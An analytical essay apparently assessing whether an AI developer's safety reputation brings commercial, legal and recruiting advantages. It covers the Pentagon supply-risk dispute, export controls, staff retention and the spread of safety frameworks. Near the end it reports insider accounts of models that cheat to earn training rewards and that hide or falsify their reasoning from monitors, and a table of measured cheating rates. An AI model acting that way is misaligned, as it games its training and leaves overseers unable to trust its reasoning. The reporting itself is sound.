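In March, Judge Rita Lin in California had already blocked the president's order and both of Hegseth's actions while the case continued. Her August ruling found that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for its speech and had denied it a chance to respond beforehand. She noted that nobody at the Pentagon had recorded a concern about supply-chain risk until the dispute became public. The threat to declare Anthropic essential to national security also made little sense if Hegseth thought the company was a saboteur. But the district court left the Pentagon free to choose a different supplier.

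The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result under the broader law. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives the fullest account. The majority assumed that Anthropic meant well but held that the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic's inability to alter a model already in use was not enough, because the Pentagon would need new versions and Anthropic would shape how they behaved. The judges also found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for rejecting a contract term rather than for its views on regulation.

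Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought the law was aimed at deceptive sabotage and did not cover a supplier that openly enforced its own terms. She also warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would face the same choice between accepting the Pentagon's demands and being labelled a threat.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, which was still open in November. The full court has overturned panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks it will probably agree to rehear this one. The second designation stands until then.

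The courts' disagreement about speech matters to any developer considering the same strategy. If Lin is right, Anthropic might have avoided the punishment by refusing quietly, but a quiet refusal would have done little for its reputation because customers would not have heard about it. If the D.C. Circuit is right, silence would not have helped, and any firm limit on lawful use is risky when the Pentagon considers the use essential.

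### Predictable models and unconditional suppliers

A safety reputation helps a developer sell to a government that wants a model that behaves predictably, but it can hurt if the government wants a supplier that sets no conditions on use.

Suppose one developer's model makes a serious mistake once in 10,000 tasks, but its contract forbids use in autonomous weapons. Another developer's model makes a serious mistake once in 500 tasks, but its contract has no conditions. A tax office would choose the first model because it is more reliable and the ban would not affect the office's work. An air force developing autonomous drones might have to choose the second, even though reliability matters more for drones than for tax returns.

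A model's ability to follow instructions and its ability to refuse them are hard to separate because the same research helps a developer improve both. A government that trusts the developer's judgement gets a better product from this research, but one that does not may see it as a way for the developer to impose its own policy.

The judges' questions at the May hearing show how this can work against a careful company. According to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, Judge Gregory Katsas worried that the model was "still unpredictable", and Judge Neomi Rao called it a "fundamental black box". These concerns counted in favour of excluding Anthropic because the government did not trust the company, although they would normally be a reason to buy from whichever developer understands its models best.

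A government can also deal with the two problems separately. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, reports that Trump signed a memo in June barring suppliers from disabling, degrading or modifying a model that troops depend on unless the government approves. If suppliers obey the memo, the Pentagon has less reason to fear sudden changes from any of them, including a supplier that forbids certain uses.

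A developer's position in the race affects how hard it can bargain. Michael admitted that the Pentagon had made a mistake by relying on a single model. That reliance gave Anthropic some power to insist on its terms, but it also gave the Pentagon a strong reason to end it. A trailing developer would have had far less power. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns. If their models had been better than Claude, he could have bought from them and would have had little need to threaten Anthropic with the Defense Production Act.

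Anthropic's limits kept Claude out of uses that the company considered dangerous, but the Pentagon could turn to other models within months. The limits would protect the public more if rivals insisted on them too, or if Congress wrote them into law.

### What the refusal cost

The direct loss was modest, at most $100 million a year from an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years. Anthropic could replace that revenue with 1,000 new customers each spending $100,000 a year, and it already had more than ten times that many customers at that level.

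The threat to the rest of its business was much bigger. Anthropic told the district court that if the full ban stood, it would lose between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related clients, and that its 2026 revenue would fall by "multiple billions of dollars". If the loss were $2 billion, Anthropic would need 20,000 new customers paying $100,000 each to replace it, more than it had. Its estimate may be high because it wanted to show the court serious harm, but the government offered no evidence against it.

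Some of the damage to Anthropic came before any court could act. More than 100 business customers contacted the company, worried about being associated with it. One partner with a multi-million-dollar annual contract switched to a rival's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, though that work had nothing to do with weapons.

Lin's ruling removed the broadest threat, but contractors still have reason to worry. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the technology trade association CCIA, calls the September decision troubling and says it adds to contractors' uncertainty. *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, written by lawyers for Law360, suggests that contractors consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely. A contractor might stop even where the law allows Claude, because switching may be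 cheaper than working out which uses are safe.

The chance of retaliation can therefore matter more than the contract. Suppose refusing costs a developer a contract worth $100 million a year but brings in $500 million a year from customers who admire the refusal. If the government retaliates, the developer loses another $2 billion. On average, refusing pays only if the chance of retaliation is below 20%.

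### The summer's export controls

The government interrupted Anthropic's business in a different way on 12 June, when a Commerce Department letter required the company to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls this an unprecedented use of export controls and notes that the rule covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone that night (Kahn, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, 2026), presumably because it could not reliably tell which users were foreign.

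The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June after a review of its national security concerns, according to *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026). Customers had been without Anthropic's newest models for 18 days.

Better evidence is needed before counting the order as a consequence of the refusal. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the government cited national security but did not publish the order. Officials may have been worried about the models' capabilities, regardless of who made them. However, a developer that warns governments about its own models gives them a reason to restrict those models. A bank whose software stopped working that night would also care more about the interruption than about the government's motive.

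### Political risk in the prospectus

Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that its positions on AI safety and regulation could lead to "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". This could include investigations, selective enforcement, worse treatment in government contracts and trouble with staff visas, according to *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026). The filing also mentions a Federal Trade Commission inquiry and a possible return of export controls.

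At least part of this warning described something that had already happened, since the government had excluded Anthropic from Pentagon contracts. Anthropic also told investors that it expected to keep speaking out and backing political groups. Its position is somewhat more believable as a costly signal because it has seen what speaking out can cost and says it will continue.

### What the refusal may have earned

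Refusing the Pentagon showed Anthropic's priorities more convincingly than most safety promises do, because the company gave up business and risked far more. The refusal was also better evidence of those priorities than the Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic loosened the same month. But people who are impressed by a refusal may not buy anything as a result.

Anthropic's share of business customers on Ramp grew quickly that spring, but the refusal was only one of several possible causes. The growth is better evidence that the blacklisting did not drive away many ordinary businesses. It is weaker evidence about defence contractors, because Ramp's sample misses many of the largest companies.

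The government argued in court that Anthropic's valuation had risen since the dispute began. Judge Lin replied that her March order had been protecting the company in the meantime. Investors may also have cared more about Claude's coding ability than about Anthropic's principles.

Because the refusal has an exact date, Anthropic could measure its effect fairly well. It could compare daily sign-ups just before and after 26 February, in the United States and in countries where the dispute got little attention. For businesses, it could compare purchases by companies that sell to the military with purchases by similar companies that do not. If the refusal attracted customers and the blacklisting deterred military contractors, the contractors' purchases should have fallen relative to those of the other companies.

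Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists briefs supporting Anthropic from a broad range of groups: 149 former judges, former heads of the armed services, Catholic theologians, and employees of OpenAI and Google. Many of these groups had their own reasons, such as protecting free speech or limiting the president's power, so their support does not mean they would pay more for Claude.

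The government also remained interested in Anthropic's technology. In April, after briefing senior officials at several agencies, Anthropic announced that it would make Mythos available for defensive cybersecurity work. News outlets soon reported that the National Security Agency and NASA were deploying it. The briefings may have built some trust, but the agencies probably wanted Mythos mainly for its capabilities. Anthropic provided some of this help free to national security customers, so the government's interest may not have brought in much money.

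### Governments outside the United States

The conflict would have looked different in Europe, where the EU's AI Act does not cover systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. Constantin notes that a European developer that refused a military use would have no designation to challenge or regulator to appeal to, so it would have to rely on its contract. A European defence ministry could still switch to another supplier.

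Standing up to the Pentagon may not help Anthropic much in selling to foreign governments. Its limit on surveillance protects Americans, and the same policy allowed the Pentagon to use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence, so it would do little to reassure a German official worried about American spying.

The export controls probably worried these governments more. Indian developers lost Fable and Mythos overnight because of a decision in Washington, and a British or German ministry that depended on the models would have lost them too. Anthropic cannot promise foreign customers that the US government will let the service continue, however careful the company is.

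This lets some trailing developers compete on a different kind of trust. Mistral, a French company whose models are behind those of the American leaders, has been building models for defence. A European government might accept a weaker model from Mistral because the US government would find it harder to switch off. Mistral would then benefit from being trusted, but it could earn that trust without doing any more safety work than its rivals.

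## Recruiting and keeping staff

Anthropic had fewer than 200 employees in late 2023, so a few good hires could change what it was able to build. A safety reputation can help a small developer recruit and keep such people. Those who worry about AI may join while the company is still a risky bet, stay when a richer rival tries to hire them, or accept less money.

Saving on salaries is probably the least important way a safety reputation helps a developer with staffing. If 100 researchers each accept $50,000 a year less than they could earn elsewhere, the developer saves $5 million a year, which would cover only a small part of the cost of training a leading model. Keeping staff probably matters more, because losing the two people who know why its training runs keep failing could set the developer back by months.

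Researchers also attract other researchers. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for the protein-structure system AlphaFold, left Google DeepMind for Anthropic in June 2026. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports that two AlphaFold colleagues soon followed.

### What workers give up for a purpose

Comparing salaries at companies with and without a mission is a poor way to measure how much staff value the mission. The best candidates can often get both high pay and meaningful work, so the two may appear to go together even if every candidate would accept lower pay for more meaningful work.

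Economists compared several job offers made to each of a group of postdoctoral biologists and found that jobs with more scope to do science paid less. The pattern depended on comparing offers made to the same person, which suggests that differences in ability would otherwise hide it.

In a survey of 1,400 junior life scientists, *The Price of Silence* found that some would give up publishing without a raise, while others wanted a large one. Scientists who saw publishing as a way to advance knowledge wanted more than those who saw it mainly as a way to get their next job. More capable scientists, whom a trailing developer most needs, also wanted more.

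In *Social Responsibility Messages and Worker Wage Requirements*, Burbano (2016) tested something closer to a safety reputation. Burbano advertised short jobs on two websites, randomly showed some workers a message about the employer's social responsibility, and recorded how much pay each worker asked for. The workers did not know they were in an experiment.

| | Amazon Mechanical Turk | Elance |
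|---|---|---|
| Workers | 434 | 79 |
| Job | Interpreting an image for one minute | Entering data into a spreadsheet |
| Message | The company gives to charity | The company wants to have a positive impact on the community and environment |
| Average pay requested without the message | 15.8 cents | $130.59 |
| Average pay requested with the message | 14.0 cents | $73.10 |

The difference on Mechanical Turk was about 12% and only marginally significant. It came mostly from workers with perfect ratings. Without the message, they asked for about 7 cents more than other workers, but with it the gap was less than 1 cent. The difference on Elance was 44%, but a few very high bids inflated it, and the median bid fell by about 38%. The Elance message also promised customers excellent service, which may have affected some bids.

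These percentages can't be used to estimate how much pay an AI researcher would give up, because the jobs lasted minutes or days and nobody was choosing a career. On Mechanical Turk, workers who took the charity programme as a sign that the employer treated its workers well asked for less pay. A completely selfish person could reason this way, so a developer's safety reputation might attract people who don't worry about AI but want a trustworthy boss.

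A company hiring on Elance got workers to accept lower pay just by describing its goals. If candidates for AI jobs respond the same way, a developer that is careless about safety could recruit them by describing safety goals.

Candidates differ a lot in how much they care whether an employer acts responsibly. *Polarizing Corporations* describes a field experiment on Brazil's largest job platform, in which job-seekers on average preferred companies with good environmental, social and governance practices. The preference was strongest among highly educated, white and politically liberal people. A related paper, *ESG Is The Most Polarizing Nonwage Amenity* (Colonnelli et al., 2025), found that groups disagreed more about these practices than about any other non-wage benefit. AI researchers are highly educated, but some of them dismiss fears about AI, and a safety reputation may put them off.

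### Who moves between AI companies

The most widely quoted figures on AI companies' staff come from SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm that tracks careers through public LinkedIn profiles. It calculated the proportion of each company's new employees who were still there two years later. Zeki Data, a British company, has since compared how many people each company hires with how many leave.

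| Company | Still there after two years (SignalFire) | Hires per departure (Zeki) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 22 (2025) |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | About 2 (third quarter of 2026) |
| OpenAI | 67% | 5.7 (2025) |
| Meta | 64% | 3 (2025) |

Anthropic's two-point lead over DeepMind in retention means very little. According to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*, Anthropic's 80% retention rate covers people it hired between 2021 and early 2023. If Anthropic hired 150 people in that period, two percentage points would be three people. Its 13-point lead over OpenAI would be about 20 people, which is harder to dismiss.

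SignalFire also found that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than the reverse, and almost 11 times more likely to leave DeepMind for Anthropic. If these are ratios of the number of moves, the companies' sizes could explain part of them. If one company has 1,000 engineers, another has 100, and 1% of each company's engineers move to the other, ten will move one way and one the other, even though the rate of leaving is the same. SignalFire thought some of the imbalance was to be expected because Anthropic was a popular new startup and DeepMind had a larger, longer-serving team.

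Later that year, Semafor's *Meta has best hiring, retention rates among Big Tech, study shows* (2025) reported on a SignalFire follow-up and noted that retention at Anthropic and OpenAI was still hard to judge because the companies were so small and young.

Zeki's sample is better. Nolan reports that it covers 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering jobs at ten companies, though it also relies on public information and may miss some staff. But any fast-growing company will score well on hires per departure, even if its staff are no more loyal than anyone else's.

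The hiring ratios can be roughly corrected for growth. Zeki puts the annual growth of these teams since 2022 at about 152% for Anthropic and 97% for OpenAI. A team of 1,000 that grows by 152% in a year while hiring 22 people for each one who leaves would lose about 72 people. A team of 1,000 that grows by 97% while hiring 5.7 for each departure would lose about 206. On these figures, Anthropic still had an advantage after allowing for growth, losing people at roughly a third of OpenAI's rate. However, the calculation combines growth since 2022 with hiring ratios for 2025, and a larger proportion of Anthropic's staff had only just arrived.

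Two moves from OpenAI to Anthropic in 2024 suggest why some researchers change employers. Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's work on controlling AI systems smarter than people, resigned in May, complained that safety had come second to "shiny products", and joined Anthropic the same month. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, moved in August to concentrate on alignment, but said that OpenAI had supported such work. He left about six months later. In July 2026 Leike was still at Anthropic and Schulman was chief scientist of a rival, Thinking Machines, according to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*.

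Leike's move is a very clear case of a safety reputation attracting a researcher. Schulman's shows that a researcher who joins a company for the work can soon leave to do it elsewhere.

### Safety or shares

SignalFire itself attributes Anthropic's success, without mentioning safety, to the company's openness to unconventional thinkers, the freedom it gives researchers, its flexible working arrangements and Claude's popularity among programmers.

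Five current and former DeepMind employees told Nolan that people were leaving because of large cash offers from Meta and Microsoft, frustration with Google's place in the AI race, low morale, and the appeal of shares in OpenAI and Anthropic before their stock market listings. Their reasons did not include safety. Of the people who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic and 21% to Meta, which has no particular reputation for caution.

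DeepMind had also made publishing harder by tightening its internal review and embargoing some papers for six months. Zeki's founder thinks this may have driven researchers away. That would fit the studies of biologists, but it would not explain why researchers who left chose Anthropic.

The best evidence that Anthropic's staff gave up money comes from 2025, when Meta was making very large offers. According to OODA Loop, Amodei refused to match them because he thought it would be unfair to equally talented engineers whom Meta had not approached, and he said that people were staying anyway. But staying may have been the better financial decision, because Anthropic's value rose so quickly that someone who cared only about money could sensibly have turned down a much higher salary. For example, an employee with $2 million of unvested shares would give up $10 million by leaving if the company's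 value then rose fivefold.

The method used with the biologists would help here. A researcher could find people who had offers from both Anthropic and OpenAI, estimate what the salary and shares in each offer appeared to be worth at the time, and count how often people took the lower offer. The sample would need to include people who turned Anthropic down.

Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms in February 2026 would be a good event to study. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in 'solidarity' with Anthropic* reports that hundreds of people at the two rivals urged their own employers to take the same position. Anthropic might have liked to hire these people. If applications to Anthropic from Google and OpenAI employees rose in the following weeks, and rose more than applications from companies whose staff had paid less attention to the dispute, Anthropic's principles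 probably contributed to the increase.

### Staff who can leave in public

When someone takes a job because of a promise, the promise is part of their compensation. Suppose a researcher accepts a salary $100,000 a year lower because the company has promised to pause when its models become dangerous. If the company then drops the promise, as Anthropic did in February 2026, the researcher loses what they gave up the money for, and a raise may not make up for it. The researcher may also know a lot about what the company is doing, and journalists will want to hear about it.

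Jacob Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic researching pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* (2026) says that he joined Anthropic earlier that year for its safety reputation. The reputation therefore attracted a rival's researcher who could help make Claude more capable, which is what a challenger would want.

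He resigned on 8 September and left the AI industry. In seven posts on X, he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were racing towards AI that can improve itself. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports an audience of more than 100 million overnight. By 13 September the thread had 169 million views, 28 times as many as Leike's when he left OpenAI, according to paddo's *I Agree With Jacob* (2026).

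*Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that Coxon told Axios he left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested. This makes his resignation a costly signal, because someone who merely wanted attention could have waited until November and collected the shares first. Some people still suspected a publicity stunt before the listing, but State of AI points out that no bank selling Anthropic's shares would have wanted this publicity.

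Anthropic could hardly dismiss Coxon as ignorant or disloyal, because some of its own staff agreed with him. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Hubinger put the chance of AI killing everyone within the decade above 10%, though he thought the risk from current models was low. Amodei then said, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him."

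A company that lets senior staff say such things while preparing to sell shares is unusually open and deserves some credit for it. But if Coxon, Hubinger and Amodei all thought the danger was real, their disagreement was about whether Anthropic should keep building. Coxon told the Wall Street Journal that Anthropic's safety work was sincere but hard to protect while competitors kept advancing. Anthropic gives much the same reason for dropping its duty to pause.

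Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's research on safeguards, resigned before Coxon did, in February, with a letter warning that "the world is in peril". Two resignations are few for a company of thousands, but losing two such people would have been more serious for a company with 150 employees.

Outsiders can learn something from resignations, because staff see things that outsiders cannot. Silence is not necessarily reassuring, though, because an employee with millions of dollars in unvested shares has a strong reason to keep quiet, and that reason gets stronger as the company succeeds.

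### What employees have asked for

Many more employees have complained about the race without leaving it. On 28 July 2026, staff at the leading companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They did not call for an immediate slowdown. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that senior executives were among the signers.

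Mowshowitz quotes a count of signatures from that evening, which uses LinkedIn for the number of employees:

| Company | Signers | Employees | Proportion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

Anthropic's staff were about three times as likely to sign the statement as OpenAI's. This is some of the better evidence that Anthropic has attracted, or at least kept, people who worry about AI. But signing was easy at Anthropic, where Amodei and several other founders had signed and the company endorsed the statement. OpenAI endorsed it too, and its chief scientist signed, but Altman was not among the prominent signers Mowshowitz lists. The organisers also seem to have concentrated on senior people, so the 90% of Anthropic employees who did not sign may include many who agreed with the statement.

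The statement put very little pressure on employers. Its signers accepted that each company faces intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone, and they directed their request at the government. An Anthropic employee could sign it and still support everything the company was doing.

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published in Axios four months later, reported sharper complaints. Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the companies, who said many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely. Researchers described models that cheat to earn training rewards, and models that hide their reasoning from the people monitoring them or write a false version of it. Some staff thought these problems were fixable, while others wanted to stop training new models entirely.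 Several feared that executives would choose profits over safety.

Mills does not say how many sources worked at each company or what proportion of employees share their fears, and people who are alarmed are more likely to talk to a reporter. Even so, Mills reports these fears at both Anthropic and OpenAI. If Anthropic's reputation had brought it a clearly safer way of building models, its employees should have been less worried than OpenAI's, and nothing in the report suggests that they were. Anthropic's employees may have been more inclined to worry in the first place, though.

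OpenAI told Axios that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", that its responsibility begins in training, and that it may hold back even when doing so is expensive. It added that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security. Six days later it announced the six-week delay to its next model. Staff pressure may have contributed, but the company had several other reasons to act, including its own security incidents.

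Employees' power to insist on such delays depends on the company needing them. If a developer had a model that could do its researchers' work, it could lose half of them and keep operating, so the threat of resignation would be weakest when the models were most dangerous.

### Past 5,000 employees

Most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community, and many from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and came to see AI as one of the most neglected dangers. Nolan reports that the company now has more than 5,000 employees. Three former employees and two other people familiar with Anthropic said it had sometimes struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew.

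Growth can change a company's culture even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose 150 of the first 200 employees joined mainly because of safety, as did 30% of the next 4,800. The number of safety-minded employees would have grown more than tenfold, but their share would have fallen from 75% to 32%. Managers who once had to persuade a sceptical majority that a release was safe could now get majority support without persuading any of the sceptics.

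Most employees also know less than they used to. Since July 2026, Anthropic has had to show its full Risk Reports to only 200 employees, about 4% of its staff. The rest may have to rely on the published version, which would make it harder for them to resign in protest over anything it leaves out.

Employees' views also matter for the company's formal promises. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Safety-minded staff could use this power to keep a commitment that the trustees wanted to weaken, but staff who cared mostly about their shares could help the founders weaken one that the trustees wanted to keep.

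The stock market listing could attract applicants who care more about the work, or applicants who care less. People who want to get rich are drawn to a private company whose shares might soon be worth several times as much. Once the company has listed at more than $1 trillion, the shares appeal to them less, so later applicants might care more about the work. But a large public company also looks like a safe, prestigious employer, which appeals to people who would never have joined a small group of researchers worried about extinction.

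A stock market listing makes it easier for existing staff to act on principle. An employee who can sell $5 million of shares no longer needs the salary, so a safety researcher with doubts can afford to leave and talk about them. Employees who joined for the money can also leave, though they will probably say less publicly.

Anthropic denies that it has changed its purpose. A spokesperson told Nolan that the company remained "true to our vision" of building AI that puts safety and people at the center. Daniela Amodei, the company's president, said at the listing that Anthropic's safety-first culture was a large part of what set it apart from other technology companies.

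Anthropic could help test this by publishing how many people leave its safety teams and its other technical teams, before and after employees are free to sell their shares. If safety staff began leaving much faster than engineers of similar seniority and wealth, the company would have trouble attributing the difference to money. An annual anonymous survey asking new employees why they joined, and whether they would still join today, would be cheap and would reveal some of the doubts of people who stay.

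## Showing a real difference once rivals publish similar policies

If a safety policy wins a developer customers, its rivals have a good reason to publish one too, and this race to the top gradually removes the first developer's advantage. A bank might have preferred Anthropic in October 2023 because no other major developer had a written plan for catastrophic risks. By the summer of 2024, OpenAI and Google DeepMind both had one, so the bank no longer had that reason to choose Anthropic, even if the three plans together had made the public safer.

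Copying a policy may also take much less effort than producing the original. A rival can write one in a few months without changing how it builds models, and few buyers will read both documents closely enough to notice. In the earlier example with a capability gap of 1, the challenger's share would fall from 83% to 50% if buyers credited the leader with two of the three points of extra safety, whether or not the leader had done the work.

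### From one company's policy to a legal requirement

The idea took a little over two years to get from Anthropic's website into law:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic publishes its Responsible Scaling Policy |
| December 2023 | OpenAI publishes a trial version of its Preparedness Framework |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind publishes its Frontier Safety Framework |
| May 2024 | At a summit in Seoul, developers promise governments that they will each publish a framework |
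| July 2025 | The EU publishes a Code of Practice whose signatories must give its AI Office a framework |
| September 2025 | California enacts SB 53, which requires large developers to publish a framework |
| December 2025 | New York enacts the RAISE Act, with a similar requirement |

A buyer would have found the same basic plan in all the early documents, which was to test models for dangerous abilities and add safeguards as those abilities appeared. Only the details differed. OpenAI rated its models as low, medium, high or critical risk in four areas, and would release only those rated medium or lower with safeguards in place. Google DeepMind defined "critical capability levels", at which a model could do severe harm without extra protection.

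Twelve companies published the safety frameworks they promised at Seoul, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a study by the research group SaferAI. Six others, including Mistral and Inflection AI, signed the pledge but did not publish a framework. DeepSeek and Alibaba never signed.

Once the law requires a framework, having one does not show that a developer is unusually careful. A developer can still stand out by what its framework promises, but SB 53 gives it a reason to promise less. The law allows fines of up to $1 million each time a developer violates its own framework, and it is harder to catch a company breaking a promise to "consider" a pause than a promise to pause. Stelling and colleagues add that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. Even the maximum fine is small, since ten customers paying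 Anthropic $100,000 a year would cover it.

Anthropic keeps its legal duties and its voluntary promises in separate documents. It says that its Frontier Compliance Framework, published in December 2025, is its framework for SB 53, and that its Responsible Scaling Policy is its own view of best practice. This separation lets the company promise more than the law requires, but it probably also prevents California from fining it for breaking the extra promises. The compliance framework covers some dangers that the voluntary policy sets no threshold for, such as cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

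### Did Anthropic cause this?

Anthropic says its policy encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt broadly similar frameworks "within a few months". It also says, more cautiously, that the principles behind these policies helped inform the rules in California, New York and the EU.

OpenAI's timing best fits the idea that rivals followed Anthropic's example, since its framework came out three months after Anthropic's. Google DeepMind published its framework eight months after Anthropic's and four days before the Seoul summit opened, so the summit could explain its timing as easily as Anthropic's example could.

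METR, the testing organisation, introduced the idea in 2023, not Anthropic, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. METR was then part of the Alignment Research Center, which Amodei credited at the UK's AI safety summit that November. If Anthropic had refused to go first, METR might have persuaded another company to do so.

Before the UK summit, the British government also asked the leading companies to publish their safety policies, and OpenAI announced that same week that it was working on one. OpenAI may have been responding to Anthropic, the British government or both.

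Government pressure explains the later frameworks better than competition for customers does. The Seoul signatories had until the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, to publish their frameworks, and Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and xAI all did so that month. Companies trying to win customers from Anthropic would have had no particular reason to wait for the same deadline. However, signing was voluntary, so the companies that signed were probably already more willing to publish than those that didn't.

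The two explanations also overlap. Amodei told the UK summit that such policies were a prototype for regulation, and governments find it easier to demand something that one company already does. Stelling and colleagues similarly argue that when one developer adopts an individual safety measure, others can no longer easily call it impractical.

Anthropic probably had a large influence on what the frameworks look like and some influence on how quickly OpenAI produced one. Governments seem to have done more than Anthropic to spread them across the industry. If governments would have required frameworks by 2025 anyway, going first set Anthropic apart for at most two years. During most of that time, very few of the businesses on Ramp were paying for Claude.

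### Exceptions for careless rivals

Rivals also adopted exceptions to their safety policies. In April 2025, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework to let it adjust its safeguards if another developer released a high-risk model without comparable ones. It would first have to confirm that the danger had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and conclude that it would not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI also promised to keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

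Anthropic had added a similar exception to its own policy six months earlier. Later in 2025, Google DeepMind added a version that lets it cite "marginal risk increases relative to competitors" when deciding whether to release a model. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* lists these three companies, along with Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, as developers that weigh their models' risks against those of competitors' models.

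This reasoning is sensible for one company at a time. If anyone can already download a model that explains how to culture a dangerous pathogen, withholding a similar model protects few people. But when several companies reason this way, the increases in risk can compound. If six developers take turns releasing a model 10% riskier than the riskiest one already available, the sixth model will be 77% riskier than the riskiest model available at the start. OpenAI's condition about overall risk could prevent this, but only if OpenAI counts the earlier increases as well as its own.

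Stelling and colleagues found that some frameworks had become vaguer in other ways. In its 2025 revision, Google DeepMind replaced three named review bodies with an "appropriate governance function". Between February and August 2025, xAI dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards and changed "would" to "may" in several promises.

Google DeepMind and xAI made these changes months before Anthropic dropped its duty to pause, though Williams and Freund may still be right to worry that rivals will follow Anthropic's retreat. By summer 2026, Meta, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had weakened or abandoned pledges to pause, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the voluntary system was weakening before governments had a lasting replacement.

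This creates an opening for another challenger. One reader of Mowshowitz's analysis of the new policy thought another company could now make bold decisions and convincingly present itself as the most safety-conscious developer.

### Other challengers that advertise caution

Moonshot, a Chinese developer, removed material about cyberattacks from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October 2026. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%.

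Moonshot therefore gave up something measurable, and outsiders can test the result because it released the model's weights in November. Once anyone can run a copy of a model, it is hard to protect in other ways, since users can simply remove a filter that screens their requests. But they can also train the missing knowledge back in. Even without such training, the model kept about five-sixths of its improvement over the previous one and would still be very useful to an attacker, so Moonshot's real sacrifice brought a fairly small reduction in danger.

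Microsoft made a broader claim in November 2025, when Mustafa Suleyman, who runs its AI division, announced a team to build "humanist superintelligence", meaning very advanced AI that serves people and stays under their control. Microsoft's own models were behind OpenAI's at the time, so it was a challenger in that sense.

Its published framework stood out less. Stelling and colleagues gave it 18%, the median score, though they praised how it explains its governance and protects employees who raise concerns. Microsoft also sells rivals' models to its cloud customers, so it can earn money from a customer who trusts Anthropic more.

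Safe Superintelligence has avoided that kind of compromise by having little to sell. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, co-founded the company in June 2024, planning to make a safe superintelligence its first product. The founders said this would protect their work from short-term commercial pressure.

Safe Superintelligence has no customers to lose by delaying or to charge more for safety, so its reputation can help it only with investors and staff. It is also absent from METR's list of twelve companies with published frameworks, so outsiders have had to judge its safety mostly by its name and founders.

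### Three ratings, two different winners

Outside ratings can help buyers tell developers apart. SaferAI scores what companies have written, while the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, asks experts to grade companies' conduct more broadly. The security company Gray Swan tests models directly, and its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (2026) reports how often they cheat.

| | SaferAI | Future of Life Institute | Gray Swan |
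|---|---|---|---|
| What it measures | Written frameworks, on 65 criteria | Company practices, on 37 indicators | How often models cheat in 25 scenarios |
| Date | Frameworks from 2025 | July 2026 | December 2026 |
| Anthropic | 34% | C+ (2.66 out of 4) | 4.1% (Claude Fable 5.2) |
| OpenAI | 33% | C (2.28) | 0.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra) |
| Google | 20% | C (2.01) | 8.0% (Gemini 4 Neon) |
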